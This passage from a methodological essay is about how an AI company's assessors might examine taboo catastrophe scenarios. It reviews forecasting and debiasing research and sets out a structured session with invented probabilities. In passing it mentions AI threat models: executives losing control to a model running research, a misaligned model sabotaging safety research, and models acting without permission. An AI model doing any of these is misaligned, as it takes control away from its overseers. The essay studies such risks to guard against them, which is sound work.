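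An invented example shows why even a good question may do so little to bring forecasters together. A concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 20% gives the system a 50% chance of passing the test, and would move to 26% if it passed and 14% if it failed. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives it a 10% chance of passing, and would move to about 1% if it passed and 0.02% if it failed. If the system passes, both become more worried, and the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 25. If it fails, the gap narrows to about 14. In this case, the two would move closer together mainly through reassuring news.

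The project was more successful at explaining the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups differed more about what would happen after 2030, and about how the world usually works, than about the next few years. The sceptics expected change to be slow and wanted very strong evidence for an unprecedented disaster, while the concerned group thought that the arrival of a more capable kind of agent made the historical record a poor guide. The groups' differences about the next few years were too small to account for the gap, and there was little sign that participants had failed to engage or had misunderstood each other.

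The two groups also agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, the median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The sceptics could imagine AI going badly over a much longer period, though their estimates for 2100 alone could be mistaken for a refusal to consider the possibility.

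No one appears to have published a follow-up of these 22 people. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked forecasts from the earlier tournament, which also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing to its general forecasting record.

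### A technique for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have taught structured techniques for decades, often without testing them. Richards Heuer developed one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, at the CIA. An analyst writes the possible explanations along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is supposed to prevent people from collecting support for whatever they already believe.

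David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts in 2018. Half had just been trained in it and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts received enough information to calculate the correct probability of each hypothesis. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's and less consistent with each other. In a related study the next year, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found mixed evidence on whether the technique reduces confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for an existing belief.

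The grid probably throws away information. Suppose a test result would appear 90% of the time if a model were deceptive and 30% of the time if it were honest. An analyst could reasonably mark the result as consistent with both explanations, and it would then have no effect on the conclusion, even though by Bayes' rule it should triple the odds of deception.

Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement from arithmetic. The probabilities that analysts gave to competing hypotheses often added up to more than 100%. If someone gives four hypotheses 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the total is 140%, and the smallest correction that brings it to 100% is to take 10 points off each. Correcting the analysts' answers in a similar way and then averaging them across people cut the average error by 61%, without any training or meetings. But averaging works only on hypotheses already on the list, so it can't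 recover a scenario that everyone was afraid to mention.

### Having to justify a judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that the effect of having to explain a judgement depends heavily on the audience. People think more self-critically if they learn early that they will have to explain themselves, as Tetlock had found before, and if they don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a judgement than about the judgement itself.

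Without these conditions, accountability can make thinking worse. People who know what the audience believes tend to move towards that view, which saves them the effort of working out an answer, and people who have already committed to a position tend to look for better ways to defend it. Accountability also does little to reduce errors that come from not knowing a rule, such as how to combine probabilities, because trying harder doesn't teach them the rule.

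Analysts at an AI company often know that their executives would like to release the model, which can bias their assessments. The company could instead have them answer to an outside reviewer whose opinion of the model is unknown. This would be harder with a taboo scenario, because everyone already knows the approved answer. An analyst who has to justify a judgement about handover to people who find the idea repellent has a strong incentive to tell them what they want to hear.

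### Methods designed for AI policy

The AI Futures Project has proposed a method called scenario scrutiny for testing ideas about AI policy. Someone who favours a treaty, for example, writes a story in which governments adopt it. The story has to specify who does what and when, including how rivals respond. Writing it may reveal that a proposal that sounds sensible in the abstract depends on a step nobody would take.

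One check is whether the world in the story is in equilibrium. In a discussion of the method, the AI Futures Project said that a plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves very differently from its incentives. The plan's author may still be able to defend it by arguing that the actor really would behave that way. One reader objected that some leaders act on impulse, so a story in which every government pursues its interests could be the unrealistic one. Another pointed out that a concrete scenario also contains hidden assumptions about authority, such as who is allowed to order a pause and who would obey. The AI Futures Project thinks authors should usually publish their proposals. Publication lets critics find these assumptions, but it makes the method a poor fit for anything authors would be punished for writing.

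Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, used a method closer to a premortem in a 2026 lecture that he turned into an essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). He assumes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and looks for the causes. He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power in a few people, and a shift of global power towards authoritarian states, but he thinks the most likely cause is a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine, as they did before the First World War.

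Looking at several failures together helped Barak see that fixing one can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted users might prevent a terrorist attack, but it would also concentrate power, which a team that analysed only terrorism could miss.

Barak's exercise leaves out much of Klein's procedure. Klein's teams examine a particular plan and write their lists independently, whereas Barak surveyed the whole field alone. Barak's illustration of a hot mess also has the slant that Gandhi found in individuals. In it, voters turn against AI, terrorists attack, the US government panics and China starts a secret programme. AI companies contribute by reserving computing power for their richest customers, and some of their models act without permission, but other people make most of the decisive mistakes. This could simply be the most likely sequence of events. Barak also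 rejects at the outset any future controlled by AI, even a materially comfortable one, so the essay treats handover as a failure to be prevented and doesn't compare it with the alternatives.

Nobody appears to have tested either method. Researchers could test scenario scrutiny by asking experts to improve policy proposals with or without it, then having judges look for fatal flaws without knowing which proposals had used it. They would also need to check for a known side effect. In many experiments, people who imagined or explained a hypothetical event then rated it as more likely, even though they had learned nothing new. Writing a vivid story about a treaty might therefore expose the treaty's weaknesses but still leave the writer too confident that events will follow the story.

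### Methods compared

The experiments used subjects such as torpedo fuses, flu plans and business strategy, on which participants could say what they thought without being punished. Human extinction is a grim subject, but it was not taboo in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates, which people were paid to hold. To test whether a method works on a taboo subject, researchers would have to collect each member's concerns privately, run the session, and count how many of those concerns were raised. A method that increased the proportion raised from two in ten to six in ten would be valuable even if it produced no new ideas.

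| Method | Measured effect | Strength of evidence | Tried on a taboo subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | More reasons for failure and lower confidence; better risk-spotting in one study and fewer errors in another; more blame on outside causes | Moderate for confidence, limited for decisions | Not in an experiment; officials have used it quietly on sensitive plans |
| Devil's advocacy | Better recommendations than consensus, but less satisfaction | Limited; laboratory groups | No |
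| Dialectical inquiry | As above, with better assumptions than devil's advocacy | Limited; laboratory groups | No |
| Sincere dissent | More and better solutions than role-played dissent | Limited; laboratory study | No |
| Delphi | More accurate answers than ordinary discussion in most older experiments | Moderate for factual questions; unknown for AI risks | Partly; the 2026 list touched on sensitive subjects, but nobody measured whether anonymity made experts franker |
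| Adversarial collaboration | Almost no change in estimates; a clearer account of why people disagree | One small, detailed study on AI | No; the subject was frightening but open to discussion |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Slightly less accurate probabilities; mixed effect on confirmation bias | Limited, but tested on working analysts | No |
| Correcting and averaging probabilities | 61% less error | Good for averaging in general; one study for this combination | No |
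| Having to justify a judgement | More self-critical thinking before an informed audience with unknown views; conformity or defensiveness otherwise | Strong; a review of many experiments | Not as a way to get people to raise a taboo scenario |
| Scenario scrutiny | None measured | Untested | No known trial |
| Looking back from an AI catastrophe | None measured | Untested | No known trial |

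## How can a group examine a possibility it does not want to consider?

Suppose an AI company asks eight people to assess its risk of causing a catastrophe. One possible future worries most of them, but nobody wants to bring it up. The company could run a session that combines the methods with the best experimental support. About half of the steps would still rest on judgement, and nobody has tested the combination.

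| Step | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the terms | The executive who commissions the session names a decision it could change, and states in writing that analysing a future is not endorsing it. | Judgement |
| 2. List scenarios | Members submit scenarios anonymously before anyone speaks. | Experiments on premortems and Delphi panels, though not on taboo subjects |
| 3. Estimate and guess | Members privately estimate each probability and guess what the others will say. The organiser shows everyone the results. | A field experiment on a different subject |
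| 4. Assume it is true | Members treat the least welcome scenario as a fact and write down what they would do. | Judgement |
| 5. Weigh the evidence | Members discuss the evidence, then estimate again in private. | Delphi experiments with factual questions |
| 6. Judge the outcome | Members discuss how good or bad the outcome would be. | Mostly judgement |
| 7. Close | The group records dissent, decides what to publish and sets a date for review. | Judgement |

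### Before anyone speaks

The executive might write that the results will help decide whether a model may approve its own training runs. If no decision is named, the team can talk frankly without changing anything. The statement about endorsement gives members an innocent reason to think about something repellent, which should protect them if observers mainly judge motives.

A group's membership affects which futures feel forbidden. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation that found people at Anthropic treat some beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans. Former employees said the company had screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office roles. In a company like that, the awkward scenario could be that superintelligence never arrives and the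 staff have given their careers to a mistake. Outsiders would be more likely to think of it. A single outsider would be easy to identify in an anonymous poll, so the company should invite at least two.

Members then submit their scenarios through an online form. People who imagine failure tend to blame outside causes, so the form should ask for at least one scenario in which the company's own decisions cause most of the damage. The organiser, who should have no influence over anyone's career, merges duplicates and rewrites every entry in the same plain style. The organiser also adds a few uncomfortable scenarios from public catalogues, so that nobody can be sure a colleague wrote any particular entry.

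Next, members estimate how likely each scenario is and guess how many colleagues would put it above some threshold, such as 2%. Comparing the guesses with the actual estimates reveals any pluralistic ignorance, where members misjudge what their colleagues think. An ordinary anonymous poll would miss this. In Riyadh, learning what other men thought changed what some men did. Eight colleagues who see each other every day may already know more about each other's opinions than those men did. If so, their guesses will be accurate, and the step will have taken only five minutes.

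### A line of retreat

The fourth step follows Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Leave a Line of Retreat*, whose title comes from Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Yudkowsky was talking to a woman who believed in souls and had apparently never asked herself how she knew they existed. He suggested that she picture a world without souls and work out what she would do in it, ignoring for the moment every reason why it couldn't be real. His practical example is a person who dreads losing their job. They can judge the chance of a layoff more fairly once they have calculated how long their savings would last and checked what other work is available.

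The eight assessors could imagine that the company's executives had put a model in charge of its research and could no longer take back control. Each member would then spend ten minutes writing down what they would do this week and what they would wish the company had done earlier. The second answer should produce ideas for safeguards, so the exercise can be useful even if the group later decides the scenario is improbable.

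Yudkowsky offers the technique as a "hope" and reports no test of it. He also writes that visualising a feared world does no harm if that world isn't real. This is doubtful, because people who imagine an event often come to think it more likely. The plan therefore includes estimates before and after the exercise. If the median rises from 5% to 9% without new evidence, the vividness of the imagined scenario may well be the cause. Yudkowsky could reply that fear had kept the first estimate too low. The group can't easily tell which explanation is right, so it should record both figures and ask members who changed their estimates to explain why.

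One commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat* objected that picturing another reality isn't much of an argument, and that it works only temporarily and only on people who have never developed reasons for their beliefs. But Yudkowsky meant the exercise only to prepare people to weigh evidence. The objection is more serious if an organiser wants the team to reach a particular conclusion, since the organiser could end the session while everyone is still picturing the scenario, before they weigh the evidence.

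Some people also can't find a line of retreat. In a discussion of *Singletons Rule OK*, a reader with a deep fear of government understood Yudkowsky's advice but saw no way to stop worrying about a "singleton", a single entity in charge of everything. A permanent handover would create the same difficulty. Yudkowsky points out that people adapt to terrible events better than they expect, and that people who become quadriplegic are less sad six months later than they had predicted. But that is little comfort about a future that nobody survives or can reverse. Group members could instead imagine the last month in which people could still prevent such a future, and plan for that month.

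### Estimating first and judging later

Members next discuss the evidence and make their second private estimates before they discuss whether the outcome would be good or bad. In the handover dispute, people repeatedly mistook Ball's prediction for a recommendation. Using separate forms to ask whether the outcome is likely and whether it would be good would make that mistake harder to make. The first insurance study also slightly supports separating the two questions, since the liberal students were no more likely than others to dispute the figures they refused to use.

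Research on accountability suggests that members should know from the start that they will have to explain their reasoning to an outside reviewer. Anonymity weakens this incentive, because people have little to justify when their names are not attached to their estimates. As a compromise, the group could answer to the reviewer jointly while individual estimates stay anonymous. It is unknown whether accountability or anonymity matters more for a taboo scenario, but it seems sensible to favour anonymity, since a member who is afraid to mention the scenario will never start reasoning about it.

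The group should record the range of estimates and the best argument from each end of the range, without naming who gave them, because an average alone would hide a serious disagreement. It should then apply the earlier test for closing a topic to anything it may withhold, and set a review date. It should also list events that would bring the review forward, such as a model gaining permission to start training runs without human approval.

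### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. The eight assessors first list their scenarios in an ordinary meeting and estimate a 6% chance that at least one will happen within ten years. The most likely, at 2.5%, is that thieves steal the company's best model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Nobody mentions the possibility that the executives will put a model in charge of research and be unable to take back control, with equally catastrophic results.

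The company then runs the session, and this scenario appears on the anonymous list. The members' private estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%, with a median of 5%. Six of the eight estimates are above 2%, yet each member guessed that only two would be.

If the new scenario is independent of the others, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is

1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.107

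or 10.7%, up from the meeting's 6%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. One of the listed scenarios might be that a misaligned model sabotages the company's safety research, which would be easier for a model that was already running the research. The general rule is

P(at least one) = 6% + 5% − P(both)

where "both" means that the new scenario happens together with at least one of the listed ones.

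| How the new scenario relates to the list | Chance of both | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 11% |
| They are independent | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Two-fifths of the new scenario's probability overlaps with the list | 2% | 9% |
| The new scenario happens only alongside a listed one | 5% | 6% |

The new scenario also changes the group's priorities. Suppose the company can afford one more safeguard. Better security would cut the risk of theft by a fifth, from 2.5% to 2%, which lowers the total risk by at most half a percentage point. Strict limits on what a model may decide would cut the new scenario's probability by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. If the new scenario doesn't overlap with those already on the list, the limits lower the total by a full point, twice as much as security. If two-fifths of its probability overlaps, they lower the total by about 0.6 points, assuming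 they work equally well in every case, and are still the better choice. If more than half overlaps, security may be better. A group that doesn't know the overlap therefore only needs to find out whether it is above or below half.

The median could be wrong, since eight colleagues can share the same mistake. Assuming independence, the lowest private estimate gives a total of about 6.5% and the highest gives 15.4%. The two members who estimated 0.5% and 1% would rather spend the money on security, while the other six would prefer the limits. The record should therefore include the two sceptics' reasons, particularly if they know something about the company's controls that the others don't.

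### Can the session stay confidential?

Groups often discuss sensitive subjects under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank. As Chatham House words it, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, who else was there or where any of them work. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide by a research organisation that holds events under the rule, stresses that participants' identities are confidential but what they say is not. One of the eight assessors could therefore tell a reporter that somebody at a meeting gave a 10% chance of executives losing control to a model. Chatham House sometimes holds events off the record when it considers the rule too weak, and a session on a taboo scenario probably needs that stricter protection.

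Neither arrangement does much to stop someone determined to talk. The rule depends on trust, according to Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule*, and the usual punishment is exclusion from later meetings. That threat will matter much less to someone who has just resigned than to someone who wants another invitation.

A promise between colleagues also doesn't bind a court. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Anthropic's "god in a box" slide, which Mills describes as a statement of product vision, became public through a lawsuit. A reader who sees only the slogan can't tell whether it was a goal, a joke or one idea among several.

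More of Anthropic's internal writing has come out through the courts. In a 2022 memo, Amodei put the chance that human-level AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%. The Washington Post found the memo in court records, according to Slashdot. The records are from a copyright suit by music publishers, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*, whose docket is on Justia. This disclosure probably did less damage than the slide, because Amodei specified what his number referred to and has given a similar figure in public.

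Asking for secrecy doesn't help either. Tech Brew (2026) describes an Anthropic project that cut the spines off millions of books to scan them. An internal planning document said, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," and Futurism could quote it because a court unsealed the document. Informal messages are no safer. Tangermann's *OpenAI in Danger After Authors Suing It Gain Access* reports that authors and publishers obtained OpenAI's internal Slack messages and emails about deleting pirated books. A company can ask for protection, but a judge decides whether to grant it. Anthropic made such a request when it tried to stop the music publishers from questioning Amodei and disclosing data about its use of pirate libraries (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fights to Shield CEO, Piracy Data in AI Copyright Suit*, 2025).

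One response is to write nothing down, as Miller and Rosenblum did with their premortems in government. No document can leak, but a lawyer can still ask people what they remember, and the group has nothing to review a year later. Amodei tried a different approach at OpenAI. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, from 2018 he pushed for a review of information hazards before the company published research. He also wrote internal memos on a computer with no internet connection and handed out printed copies. Heavy secrecy can make colleagues suspicious of the people trying to warn them. A former OpenAI executive later said the safety team had felt like a priesthood.

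The best compromise is probably a short written record, drafted on the assumption that a hostile reader will see it. Every page should say that the group is examining the scenario, not proposing it, and should give the estimate alongside the main objection to it. A page that makes sense on its own is harder to misuse than a slogan on a slide. The organiser should delete the raw submissions on a schedule agreed in advance, if the company's lawyers confirm that this is legal. American companies generally have to keep relevant documents once they expect a lawsuit, and deleting them at that point could do more harm than their contents would.

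Publishing also carries legal risks. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes it as an antitrust case, one about competitors coordinating when they should compete. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. These are only allegations, but rival companies have reason to be careful if they want to hold a joint session. They could compare probabilities and reasons, and leave any talk of release dates to a meeting with lawyers present, although for some scenarios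 slowing down is the safeguard they most need to discuss.

### How the session can fail

In a team of eight, people recognise each other's opinions and favourite phrases. The organiser can check for this by asking members to guess who wrote each scenario. Random guesses among seven colleagues would be right about 14% of the time, so if members name the author half the time, the list isn't anonymous. If the answers are unanimous, even a perfect form can't hide what each member thinks.

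For the most sensitive questions, the organiser can use a survey method called randomised response. Each member tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Others can then infer little from any one person's "yes", but the organiser can still estimate the true number from the total. If six of the eight members really do put the scenario's probability above 2%, the organiser should expect about seven yeses, from those six and one of the two sceptics. Chance can easily distort the count in such a small group, so the method works better in a larger one.

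A leader who speaks first can undo the benefit of collecting estimates privately. Second-round answers that cluster around the leader's figure suggest this has happened if the leader gave no new evidence. Subordinates can adopt a leader's denial, as in Bénabou's model, so even a leader with good judgement should submit a written estimate and speak last. Excluding the leader from the discussion would be safer still, but the leader may then find the conclusions easy to ignore.

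The session can also become a ritual. Members may enjoy being frank once a quarter, and the company can tell outsiders that it considers every possibility, while its plans stay the same. One session may confirm an existing decision because the decision was right, but if five in a row change no budget, test or rule, something is probably wrong. To detect this, the group should give each recommendation to a named person with a deadline, and begin the next session by checking what that person did.

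After a leak, the next list of scenarios may be shorter and blander, with people saying in private what they no longer write on the form. If executives hunt for the person who proposed the leaked scenario, nobody will propose another. They would do better to defend the exercise in public and limit any investigation to the leak. They should also ask why someone went to the press. The current and former staff who described Anthropic's culture to the Washington Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

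Finally, a shocking scenario can take over the discussion after years of silence. In the invented example, the executives' loss of control accounts for less than half of the risk, even if it doesn't overlap with the list at all. If it takes up nine-tenths of the afternoon, the team is now neglecting theft and sabotage instead. The organiser can prevent this by dividing the time before the discussion starts. If the outcomes are equally bad and equally preventable, a scenario at 5% should get about twice as long as one at 2.5%, even if there is far more to say about it.
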